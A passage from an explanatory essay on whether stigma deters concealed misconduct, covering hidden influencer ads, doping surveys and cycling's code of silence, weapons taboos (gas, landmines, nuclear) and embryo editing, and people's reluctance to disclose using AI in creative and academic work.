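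Labelling advertisements may also make influencers' posts less popular. Ershov and Mitchell give the example of four posts that the celebrity Kylie Jenner made within a few days in 2018. An ordinary one drew over 5 million likes and a labelled advertisement 1.8 million. Four posts prove little, and people may have preferred the pictures in one of them. MediaCat's *Study: Disclosure doesn't damage social media ads* describes an analysis by a marketing firm and the influencers' trade body in which labelled advertisements got more likes and comments than unlabelled ones. It also cites an academic meta-analysis that found no significant direct effect of disclosure on marketing results. The trade body has an interest in finding that labels do no harm, and the influencers who choose to label may make better advertisements. Still, labelling probably does less harm than influencers fear, but an influencer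 who believes it will lose her work to less honest rivals has a reason to hide the payment even if she is wrong.

Mitchell proposes letting advertisers choose whether to be bound by a disclosure rule. Companies that want their recommendations trusted would accept the rule, with fines for breaking it, and the rest would declare that they do not follow it. Followers would then know whom to doubt without having to detect hidden advertising themselves. He concedes that nobody has tried this.

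### How many athletes dope?

Unlike hidden advertising, doping has a large organisation looking for it all the time, yet few tests come back positive. Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2026), in *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models*, put positive tests at about 1% a year and sanctioned violations at 0.6% to 0.7% of the athletes tested. Either few athletes dope, or the tests miss most of those who do because a test only works while traces of the drug remain in the body.

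Asking athletes directly is unreliable, because an admission could end a career. In *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*, Ulrich, Pope and colleagues (2018) used a method that could not expose anyone. Each athlete thought of a person whose birthday they knew, without saying who it was. If the birthday fell on the 1st to the 10th of a month, the athlete answered a harmless question about whether it was in the first half of the year. Otherwise, the athlete said whether they had knowingly broken anti-doping rules in the past 12 months. The researchers saw only a "yes" or a "no" and did not know which question it answered.

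They could nevertheless work out the rate for the whole group. Suppose that 900 athletes take part and 390 say yes. About a third of them, 300, will have answered the birthday question, and about half of those, 150, will have said yes. The other 240 yeses must come from the 600 athletes who answered the doping question, so 240/600, or 40%, admitted to doping. In general,

doping rate = (share of all answers that are yes − (1 − p) × ½) / p

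where p is the chance of getting the doping question. In the real survey, p was 0.671.

The researchers surveyed 2,167 athletes at two events in 2011, the World Championships in Athletics in Daegu, South Korea, and the Pan-Arab Games in Doha, Qatar. Around 93% of those they approached agreed to take part. The researchers estimated that 43.6% of athletes in Daegu and 57.1% in Doha had doped. Official testers found 2 positives among 440 athletes in Daegu and 24 among 670 in Doha.

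The method is well protected against random answers. If half the athletes in Daegu had pressed a button at random, the true rate would still have been about 37%. The method is much more vulnerable to people pressing "yes" without reading, which some may have done after pressing "yes" twice to start the survey. If a fifth of the athletes in Daegu had done that, the true rate would have been only about 23%. Ulrich and colleagues tried to remove such answers by dropping the fastest 30% or more of respondents, which lowered the estimates to 30–31% and 45–49%.

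Athletes at both events also took a different anonymous survey. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) published the results eleven years later. Athletes read five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many were true. Andrea Petróczi had helped to invent this method and had also co-written the 2018 paper. This survey produced much lower estimates.

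| Measure | Daegu | Doha |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tests at the event | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| Birthday method, all answers | 43.6% | 57.1% |
| Birthday method without the fastest answers | 30–31% | 45–49% |
| Counting method, as Petróczi and colleagues analysed it | 21.2% | 10.6% |
| Counting method, as reanalysed in the 2023 reply | 36.7% | 39.9% |

The last line comes from a reply by Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, in which they argue that many athletes lost count. Each birthday statement had an even chance of being true, so the average answer should have been at least 2 even if nobody doped, but in Daegu it was 1.8. Petróczi's team assumed that some athletes had picked a low number to be safe, while Ulrich's team also allow for forgetting. The Doha results support the reply too, because the counting method implied that only 8.6%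 of athletes there took vitamins or other supplements, when studies of elite athletes usually find about 70%.

Petróczi and colleagues also have a good counterargument, citing an experiment in which the same people took both kinds of survey. The result was 12.8% by counting and 55.4% by the birthday method. With results this far apart, neither method can settle the matter by itself. Yet even Petróczi and colleagues' own estimate for Daegu is about forty times the rate of positive tests there.

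Broader evidence suggests that the two 2011 events were unusual, or that the birthday method overestimates. Sagoe's team combined 34 studies that put indirect questions to 46,052 participants. About 13% to 14% of competitive athletes admitted to doping in the past year. However, many of them competed below elite level, and on average 29% of respondents seemed not to follow the instructions. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* (2024) used a more direct survey and put the figure between 6.5% and 9.2%. If 14% of athletes dope in a given year and 0.65% are sanctioned, about one in twenty dopers is caught each year. That is a rough guess, because the two figures describe different groups and some sanctioned athletes broke the rules by accident.

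### Cycling's code of silence

Team-mates often know about doping that drug testers miss. In professional cycling in the 1990s and 2000s, riders shared hotel rooms, doctors and sometimes syringes, so colleagues were likely to find out if a rider doped. Their response depended on the norm inside the sport, and many riders punished people who talked about doping more readily than people who doped. Journalists called this the omertà, after the Mafia's code of silence.

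Customs officers exposed the first major scandal in July 1998, when they stopped a Festina team car near the Franco-Belgian border and found it full of drugs, including erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that raises the number of red blood cells. A year later Christophe Bassons, a French rider with a reputation for racing clean, wrote in a newspaper column that doping continued. Other riders stopped speaking to him. Lance Armstrong, the American who was leading the Tour de France, rode up beside him during a stage and told him to go home. Bassons left the race two days later. In 2004 the Italian Filippo Simeoni, who had testified against a doctor who worked with Armstrong, joined a breakaway in the Tour. Armstrong chased him down, although Simeoni was no threat to his lead, and afterwards mimed zipping his lips.

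Judged by the six conditions for a self-enforcing norm, the peloton was very well suited to enforcing one. Riders watched each other closely, met all season for years, and could easily punish a rival by refusing to help in a race. But these conditions protected a norm that accepted doping. Bicchieri's idea of a reference network explains how that could happen while the public despised doping. A rider's next contract depended on the opinions of team-mates and managers, many of whom doped or allowed it. A young rider who stayed clean could also expect to lose races to those who doped.

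The law helped Armstrong hide his doping before it helped expose it. He sued *The Sunday Times* for libel over an article that raised suspicions about him, and the newspaper paid £300,000 to settle in 2006. Six years later the US Anti-Doping Agency published sworn testimony from eleven of his former team-mates, and he lost his seven Tour titles. Many of the witnesses had kept quiet until investigators questioned them under oath or under threat of a ban.

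Governing bodies have mixed motives too, because every exposed champion damages the sport they sell. The 2018 survey appeared nearly six years after the athletes had answered it. Its authors attribute the delay to negotiations with the World Anti-Doping Agency and the athletics federation over the right to publish. Play the Game's *Study shows at least 30% doping prevalence in 2011 athletic championships* reports that, when the survey came out, athletics' own integrity unit agreed that the rate of doping was well above the rate of positive tests.

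### What the anti-doping system added

Governments and the Olympic movement founded the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) in 1999, after the Festina scandal. Its code, in force since 2004, gives nearly all international sports one list of banned substances and similar penalties. An athlete banned in one country cannot simply compete in another or switch sports. The sanctions are private, although governments pay about half of WADA's budget and support the code through a treaty.

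Under the code's rule of strict liability, athletes are responsible for any banned substance in their bodies, however it got there. Officials need not prove that an athlete meant to cheat, which would often be impossible. She can shorten her ban, or sometimes escape it, but only if she proves that she bore little or no fault. Strict liability makes punishment far more certain after a positive test, but an athlete who took a contaminated supplement can lose a season and her reputation before she clears herself.

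Testers can also arrive without warning. Athletes in the top testing group must name a place and an hour each day when they will be available, and three missed tests or filing failures within a year count as a violation. The biological passport, which cycling introduced in 2008, detects the effects of doping instead of the drug itself. It records an athlete's blood values over several years and compares each new sample with that history. The hormone EPO, for instance, raises the number of red cells, and the body makes fewer young ones after the athlete stops taking it. An unusual pattern can reveal doping even after the hormone has left the body.

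Biological passport data from athletics suggest that about 14% of athletes doped, far more than the share of positive tests. But Sagoe and colleagues note that factors other than doping can change the blood values the passport tracks, and that it is mainly useful in endurance sports. Some athletes also adapted by taking very small doses, which early versions of the passport failed to flag. Smaller doses limit how much athletes can gain from doping, so even imperfect detection may do some good.

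### Doping in the open

Athletes in the Enhanced Games do not need to hide their doping. Aron D'Souza, an Australian lawyer and businessman, announced the Games in 2023 as a competition in which athletes could use performance-enhancing drugs under medical supervision. The organisers scheduled the first edition for May 2026 in Las Vegas, with swimming, sprinting and weightlifting. They offered $250,000 for winning an event and $1 million for beating the world record in the 50-metre freestyle or the 100-metre sprint.

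Officials condemned open doping even though it does not deceive rivals. It still endangers athletes' health and, in their view, puts pressure on others to follow. WADA called the project dangerous, and in June 2025 World Aquatics, which governs swimming, adopted a rule that lets it exclude anyone who competes in or supports such an event, including coaches and doctors. World Aquatics seems to have adopted a formal rule because it did not trust disapproval to keep swimmers away.

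Athletes' decisions about whether to join the Enhanced Games are the clearest evidence of how much the stigma deters them. The first prominent recruit, the Australian swimmer James Magnussen, had already retired. The American sprinter Fred Kerley joined in 2025 while provisionally suspended over missed drug tests. Both had few ordinary competitions left to lose, so their joining fits the argument about repeated dealings. Ben Proud, a British swimmer who won Olympic silver in 2024, had more at stake. He said one race could earn him as much as 13 years of winning world titles. UK Sport, which funds Olympic athletes, condemned his decision. Most elite athletes have not followed him, but stigma and the threat of exclusion both discourage them, and we cannot tell from so few recruits how much each contributes.

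### Both practices against the six conditions

Stronger condemnation would do little where detection is rare. Rough figures for doping suggest a one-in-twenty chance of discovery. At those odds, the damage to an offender's reputation would have to be twenty times as large as the gain from breaking the rule before it deterred anyone. Heavier disgrace also gives offenders and the organisations around them more reason to keep the secret.

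| Condition | Hidden advertising | Doping |
|---|---|---|
| Others can see the breach | Rarely. Followers see the post but not the payment. | Rarely for outsiders. Team-mates often know. |
| They can tell who did it | Yes, once the payment is known, because the post carries a name. | Yes, if a test is positive. Strict liability settles most arguments about intent. |
| Members meet again, and offenders cannot escape | Weak. New followers may never hear of the offence. | Strong. In cycling, this protected the code of silence. |
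| Punishing costs little | Leaving takes a moment, but one follower's departure has no effect. Brands and platforms would lose income. | Witnesses risk their jobs, and federations risk scandal. |
| Members agree on what counts | Only partly. Free gifts and vague labels cause disputes. | Mostly, because a written list exists, but some teams treated doping as part of the job. |
| The breach gains little compared with good standing | Varies, from about $10 a post to more than $1 million. | Often fails. A small improvement can decide a career. |

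## Have taboos restrained dangerous technologies?

A taboo is a norm so strong that people treat breaking it as unthinkable, whatever they might gain. Weapons are a harder test of disapproval than cheating in sport, because a government that refuses a weapon may lose a war. No world police force exists to punish a government that breaks the taboo, so much depends on what other governments think and are prepared to do.

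### Poison gas

Delegates at a peace conference in The Hague banned asphyxiating shells in 1899, before anyone had developed one. The political scientists Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald trace the taboo on chemical weapons to this ban, and argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that the delegates accepted it largely because they thought it hardly mattered. Germany released chlorine in the trenches in 1915, defending it as no crueller than artillery, and its enemies soon used gas too.

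After the First World War, the chemical industry and the armies' gas departments in the United States and Britain exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and keep their budgets. This unintentionally strengthened the case for a ban. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a treaty clause prohibiting gas, although his expert advisers wanted to treat it like any other weapon. The treaty never took effect, but diplomats reused the clause in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed the use of gas but left states free to stockpile it.

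The armies of the Second World War had large stocks of poison gas but hardly used it on the battlefield. Fear of retaliation explains much of this in Europe but less in the Pacific, where, according to Price and Tannenwald, American forces could have gassed Japanese troops in caves and tunnels without facing retaliation in kind. Historians also point out that armies were unprepared for gas warfare. Price and Tannenwald reply that armies were unprepared partly because the stigma attached to gas had kept it from becoming a standard weapon.

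The taboo against chemical weapons protected some people better than others. Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935–36 and argued that Ethiopia was not a civilised nation. Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s and admitted it only in the last year of the war. Neither government faced much punishment specifically for using gas.

Law later added a way to find hidden stocks of chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans making and owning these weapons as well as using them. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), visits chemical plants and checks that members destroy the weapons they declare. Disapproval alone would not have given a government the right to inspect another country's factories. By July 2023, members had destroyed every declared stockpile.

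### The breaches in Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. The United States responded by threatening to bomb the Syrian government, but held off when Syria agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and hand over its declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes. Without the taboo on chemical weapons, the United States might not have made the threat, but the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, gave way because he faced air strikes, not because of disapproval alone.

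Price argued in *Taboo or Not Taboo* (2013) that the attack had reinforced the taboo. Both sides in the war denied using gas, which suggested that they thought no legitimate government could admit to it. He made a similar point about earlier offenders in an interview for BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*. The denials are good evidence that everyone knew the rule, but much weaker evidence that it deterred anyone, because those who knowingly break a rule also have reason to deny it.

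By early 2019, the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank in Berlin, had counted 336 chemical attacks in Syria, about nine in ten of them after Ghouta. Most involved chlorine, which Syria could keep legally because it has so many civilian uses. Chlorine is heavier than air and sinks into cellars where people shelter from shelling, so it was useful to an army trying to empty a rebel district.

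Punishment for Syria's chemical attacks was late and patchy. American missiles hit a Syrian airbase after a sarin attack in April 2017, and the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites after an attack on the town of Douma a year later. Russia used its veto in the UN Security Council to end an inquiry that had assigned blame. OPCW members then gave their own inspectors the job of assigning blame, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, a penalty that would do little to deter a ruler who expects to lose his country and perhaps his life. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* notes that prosecution of many of those involved seemed unlikely.

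Even so, very few governments have followed Assad in using chemical weapons. Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Chemical Weapons* points out that someone has used them in almost every decade since their invention, but most wars in those decades were fought without them.

### How campaigners disgraced the landmine

Anti-personnel mines were ordinary equipment in most armies when six charities founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. A mine explodes under whoever steps on it, often years after the war has ended, and the campaigners publicised the cases of farmers and children who had lost legs. They also questioned the military value of mines. In 1996 a study by the International Committee of the Red Cross, endorsed by serving and retired officers, found little evidence that mines had decided past wars. Governments could therefore feel that they were losing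 little by giving them up.

The resulting treaty, the Ottawa Convention, bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) records that 122 countries signed it on 3 and 4 December 1997. By 2025 it had 166 members.

China, Russia and the United States stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty, so their conduct shows how well stigma restrains countries that have no legal duty. The American record was at first encouraging. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the United States made no new mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and paid more than any other country for clearing them. But although it still insisted that it needed mines to defend South Korea, it had little use for minefields in the wars it fought in those years, because it had overwhelming air power. Russia did have a use for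 mines, and has laid them on a vast scale in Ukraine.

American restraint then weakened quickly. President Biden approved a transfer of mines to Ukraine in late 2024 as a limited exception. According to Abramson, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded Biden's 2022 restrictions on 2 December 2025, so that commanders could use some types of banned mine anywhere in the world. He needed only a memo to do this because no treaty prevented it.

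### Russia's neighbours leave

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Treaty. Baltic Sentinel's *Baltic States and Poland Withdraw from Ottawa Treaty on Anti-Personnel Mines* reports that they said the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. Finland followed two weeks later.

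| Country | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Estonia evidently still thought it owed other countries a justification for withdrawing, and it gave one at some length in the notice that the UN circulated, United Nations' *Estonia* (2025). It argued that Russia's war against Ukraine posed "an existential threat to neighbouring states" and that mines, combined with other weapons, could help slow an invasion. It called withdrawal "a limited and proportionate response" and promised to keep protecting civilians under the laws of war. Assad had hidden his breach, whereas Estonia gave notice, waited six months and left the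 treaty lawfully.

These five countries come close to a natural experiment. Between 2012 and 2025, the threat from Russia grew and made minefields more valuable, while the treaty's wording and the cruelty of mines stayed the same. All five joined the treaty when giving up mines seemed to carry little risk, before Russia first attacked Ukraine in 2014. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again, and Brussels Signal (2025) reported that Lithuania would begin in early 2026 in cooperation with Finland.

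The threat from Russia does not fully explain why countries have left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, because Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in. Norway's border is short and remote, so mines would be less useful there than in Estonia. But a country that has built part of its reputation on a norm also has more to lose by dropping it, and Norway hosted the conference that adopted the treaty's text. Its government argued that leaving would weaken the stigma on mines everywhere.

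The law did little to stop members from leaving the treaty, and one clause may have led them to leave sooner. A member that is at war when its six months' notice expires must remain until the war ends, so a country that fears invasion has a reason to leave early. Ukraine was already at war and could not leave this way, so in July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the treaty. The other members replied in December that the treaty does not allow suspension, but they had no means of enforcing this.

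Critics such as Stohl, in *Undermining a Landmark Landmine Convention*, see the withdrawals as eroding a global norm about thirty years old. The convention still has more than 160 members after the five departures, and MAG, a mine-clearance charity, has urged the five countries to keep observing the norm from outside. The latest casualty figures show no effect of the withdrawals. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020 according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), but ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to Myanmar and Syria. The withdrawals are more likely to harm the norm later, if other frightened governments cite them as a precedent.

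### Edited babies

Scientists, unlike governments, work under courts that can jail them. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had altered the genes of twin girls when they were embryos. He had used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to try to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent infection by washing the sperm, so the editing exposed the twins to risks for almost no medical benefit. Such edits also pass to later generations, a major reason many people object to them.

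More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the experiment as "crazy" within a day or so. He Jiankui's university dismissed him in January 2019. That December a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. China had guidelines against implanting edited embryos but no law that specifically made it a crime, so the court convicted him of practising medicine illegally. In 2021 the legislature made it a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison.

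Disapproval did not stop He Jiankui beforehand. He had told a handful of foreign scientists about his plans, and some privately urged him not to go ahead, but none raised a public alarm. He also seems to have misjudged how the people whose opinion he valued would react, since he hired a publicist and prepared videos, apparently expecting applause. He cited as support a 2017 report by the US National Academies, which said that trials might one day be acceptable for serious diseases under strict oversight. Scientists agreed that editing embryos was premature but disagreed about whether it was always wrong.

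The reaction probably deterred others. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to implant edited embryos too, but he promised to seek official approval, and Russia's health ministry called the idea premature. It is hard to separate the effect of disgrace from that of He's prison sentence, which came within months. Few people had a strong reason to risk either. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one, so editing offers them little additional benefit.

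Investors began to bet on a larger market for embryo editing in 2025. In May, three professional bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. Preventive, a company in San Francisco, still raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe. Its backers included Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The entrepreneur Cathy Tie co-founded another company, Manhattan Genomics, the same year.

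By September 2026 Tie was running Origin Genomics in New York. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, reports that the company was using cells to test its technique for repairing defective genes and hoped to show that the benefits outweigh the risks. The stigma no longer prevents companies from hiring staff and raising money for such research in the United States, where private embryo research is legal in most states. Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo would be harder, because Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration since late 2015 from considering any trial that would do so. A company could look for a more permissive country, which would show how much of the restraint had depended on American law.

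### Would Americans use the bomb?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Tannenwald argues that this is partly because of a taboo. She and Price point out that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain it, because the United States had a near monopoly for about a decade and still did not use the bomb in Korea or in the crises over Berlin and Taiwan's offshore islands. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wanted to treat small nuclear weapons like any others. Price and Tannenwald write that public opposition worried the two men more than any material obstacle. By the 1991 Gulf War, a senior official could reportedly dismiss the nuclear option by saying, "We just don't do things like that."

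If public opinion restrained Eisenhower, it matters how firm that opinion is. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested this with an invented news story. Americans read that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a laboratory in Syria, and that the president could destroy the laboratory with either conventional or nuclear missiles. Both strikes were expected to kill the same number of civilians, and the nuclear strike always had a 90% chance of success. The researchers varied only the conventional strike's chance of success. It was 90%, 70% or 45%, depending on the version.

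When both weapons were equally likely to work, about 19% of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike had only a 45% chance of success, about half did. Even more said they would approve of a nuclear strike if the president had already ordered it. People who opposed it mostly worried that it would set a precedent for others to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. That is a prudent reason for restraint, but it could disappear if the danger seemed remote. A real taboo should not weaken this much when the alternative is less reliable.

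In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) used a higher-stakes scenario adapted from earlier work by Sagan and Valentino. They asked 2,957 American adults to imagine a ground war against Iran that the United States would eventually win but could end at once with a nuclear strike on a city. The researchers varied how many American soldiers would die without the strike, and whether the strike would kill 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians.

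| American soldiers who would die without the strike | Support if it kills 100,000 civilians | Support if it kills 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Number not mentioned | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 40,000 | 50% | 35.9% |

When few soldiers were at risk, killing twenty times as many civilians made almost no difference to support for a nuclear strike. More than a fifth of respondents chose the bomb to save just 100 soldiers. The sample came from a paid online panel with roughly equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole country, but the pattern is hard to dismiss because it agrees with the earlier experiment. Lawfare describes further surveys in the United States and India that found 37% to 54% support even when another country would carry out the strike. None of the imagined targets had nuclear weapons, so respondents had no reason to fear nuclear retaliation.

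A weaker form of Tannenwald's claim is consistent with these results. Her evidence concerns leaders, who would have to give the order and face their allies afterwards, while a survey respondent answers alone and hears no objections from generals or foreign ministers. Many respondents also showed restraint. Half of Slovic's respondents refused the smaller strike even if refusing meant 40,000 American deaths, and nearly two-thirds refused the larger one. But a leader who wanted to use the bomb could probably count on more public support than the word "taboo" suggests, at least at first.

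### Do taboos last only where the thing is useless?

Realists in international relations, who think that states follow their interests and that norms matter little, explain these cases by saying that governments ban weapons they don't need. Gas drifts with the wind and masks protect against much of it, and the Red Cross had told governments that mines decided few wars. When mines became valuable to Russia's neighbours, those countries left the treaty within a year. He Jiankui's technique offered parents almost no benefit. On this view, people call something taboo only after they have decided to do without it. This objection matters for proposals to stigmatise AI development because companies and governments already find AI very useful.

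Price and Tannenwald reply that soldiers did consider these weapons useful. Gas would have helped against troops crowded on the beaches at Dunkirk in 1940 and on D-Day, and American commanders planned for decades to fight with small nuclear weapons. They also argue that a weapon's usefulness depends partly on how much an army has invested in it, and a taboo discourages that investment. Officers who expect never to receive permission to use gas don't train with it or design better shells, so after twenty years it is less useful than it might have been. The nuclear taboo also pushed the United States to spend heavily on precise conventional weapons, which made small nuclear ones easier to do without.

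This second reply gives a persuasive account of how a taboo can work, but it is difficult to test in any one case, because a weapon that was always poor looks much like one that stigma kept from improving. Embryo editing may be the best illustration. Stigma and the law kept most clinics away from it after 2018, so nobody gained the experience that would have made it safer and more attractive. Meanwhile, other scientists were improving gene editing to treat patients, which carries no stigma, and the new companies can borrow their methods. A taboo can hold back a technology in this way only while the skills it needs have no respectable use.

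The reply also fits the history of gas better than that of mines. Diplomats condemned gas shells before any army had developed them, so no general had to give up a weapon he relied on. Armies had laid mines for decades before the 1997 treaty banned them and still knew how to use them, and Finland had planned its defence around them until it joined the treaty. When the threat returned, relearning was easy. Disapproval can keep a government from coming to rely on a weapon, but it is much less effective once the government knows what the weapon can do and believes it may soon need it.

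## Does stigma deter deceptive uses of AI or drive them out of sight?

Disapproval is most likely to deter people from using a technology before they come to rely on it, and many already rely on AI tools for writing, drawing and composing. Carnevale (2026), in *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI*, cites a 2024 survey of more than 2,500 creative professionals in which about 83% said they used AI in their work. Many of their readers and clients still think less of work made with it. People who dislike AI want others to stop using it, while people who object only to deception would be satisfied if users disclosed it. Much evidence suggests that many users instead keep using AI without disclosing it.

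### What an admission costs

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on how disclosing AI use affects trust. More than 5,000 people judged professors, analysts, artists, investment funds and others, some of whom admitted to using AI. In every experiment, people placed less trust in those who admitted it. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that in these experiments, students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that he used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

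Trust fell even when people softened their disclosure by saying that AI had only proofread their work or that a human had reviewed the result. It also fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so a legal duty to label AI content, like the European Union's, would not prevent this loss of trust by itself. But trust in people fell even further when somebody else exposed their AI use, for example with an AI detector.

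In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann trace the loss of trust to three suspicions. In their example, a personnel manager tells her team that she used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates. Her colleagues may find this an odd way to hire, suspect her of taking the easy way out, and doubt that the shortlist reflects her own judgement. An experiment with invented scenarios supported this account. Schilke and Reimann warn that the loss of trust can encourage people to hide their AI use, and that it penalizes those who comply with disclosure rules even when their work is just as good.

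Readers of fiction and poetry react similarly. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, reports 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants. ChatGPT had written the samples, but the researchers told some readers that the author was human. Readers who believed that AI had written a piece, or helped to write it, rated it lower, mainly because it seemed less authentic. The average drop was 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The researchers tried describing the AI in more human terms and presenting the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the penalty.

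Fame does little to protect a composer from the stigma of using AI. Carnevale, Anand Benegal and Lynne Vincent played people a short piece of music and attributed it either to the Oscar-winning film composer Hans Zimmer or to a first-year music student. Both composers lost reputation when listeners heard that they had worked with AI, although listeners assumed that Zimmer had relied on it less.

### When silence pays

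These penalties leave someone who has already used AI with a reason to hide it. Suppose that admitting it costs a designer 18 points of a client's trust, and that exposure by someone else costs her 30. Both numbers are invented, though the first is close to the drops that Schilke and Reimann measured. If the detection rate is q, silence costs her 30q on average, so honesty is the cheaper choice only when

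30q > 18, or q > 0.60

At a detection rate of 10%, she loses an average of 3 points by staying silent, a sixth of what she would lose by being honest. People may therefore stay silent even when being exposed is much worse than owning up.

A buyer assumes the worst about a used car if the seller won't discuss the engine, because the owner of a good car would gladly talk about it. Silence is revealing in this way only if people with nothing to hide gain by saying so, and Carnevale's team found that they may not. In their second experiment, people judged an advertising employee with a reputation for creativity. Depending on the version, the employee admitted using AI for creative work, said they used it only for administrative tasks, said they avoided it, or did not mention it. Admitting creative use damaged the employee's reputation, but the employee who claimed to avoid AI was rated no better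 than the one who said nothing.

People who don't use AI thus have little reason to say so, which lets people who do use it hide among them. The finding comes from a single scenario, in which the employee's denial was slightly preachy because it included the view that creativity should come from one's own thoughts and experiences. A plainer denial might have been received better.

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) found in four experiments with 4,439 people that those who used AI at work both expected and received worse evaluations. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 48,340 people in which more than half reported concealing their use of AI and presenting its output as their own.

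### Journals that ask and seldom hear

Academic journals provide a large test of what happens when authors must disclose AI use but readers can rarely detect it. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025; published in *PNAS* in 2026) examined 5,114 journals and more than 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy. Nearly all of these policies permitted AI but required authors to declare it, and only 27 journals banned it.

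He and Bu estimated how much of the writing came from AI using statistical traces, such as a sudden rise in words that chatbots use unusually often. This method works for large groups of papers but cannot prove that any one author used AI. The share of AI writing rose steeply after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and it grew about as fast in journals with an AI policy as in those without one.

They also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found only 76 that disclosed AI help with writing, about one in a thousand. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later. By then, about 40 papers showed signs of AI for every one that disclosed it, which implies that roughly 17% of papers showed such signs.

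*When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) points out that He and Bu's analysis does not establish that the policies caused the rise in disclosure. Two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use came from journals with a policy, but such journals made up about 70% of the sample. We would expect roughly that share if policies made no difference, provided that journals with and without policies publish similar numbers of papers.

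The ratio of 40 to 1 exaggerates how many authors broke a rule. He and Bu could not distinguish authors who used AI to polish their grammar from those who had it write the paper, and some journals do not require authors to declare light editing. They looked for declarations only in the methods and acknowledgements sections, but a few journals collect them in a cover letter or an online form. Their method can also mistake formulaic prose, or the English of non-native speakers, for AI writing. They did not know when each policy began, so they could not rule out that some policies may have been too new to affect papers already in progress.

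Authors may not declare their use of AI because they fear stigma, as the headline of Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) suggests. He and Bu suggest this too, but they did not ask authors for their reasons. They also think that many authors don't know the rules or can't tell when they apply. A critic quoted in Bradford's *AI policies fail to reduce undisclosed AI use* wants publishers to retract papers that break the rules faster and to drop the exemption for light editing, because nobody can say where light editing ends.

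Disclosure is far more common at some computer science conferences, which matter as much as journals in that field. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found a statement about AI in 40% of papers accepted by EMNLP 2025, a major conference on language processing, and in 64% of papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). ICLR required disclosure and said it would reject papers with extensive undisclosed AI use. That threat may have raised the rate, but computer scientists are probably also more comfortable with AI than most academics.

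These authors most often disclosed using AI to polish text and edit code, which the 109 researchers in Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey considered less important to declare than using it to help design the research. Polishing may be the most common use, but an author who wanted to satisfy the rule with as little harm to her reputation as possible would write much the same statement.

### How one conference caught its reviewers

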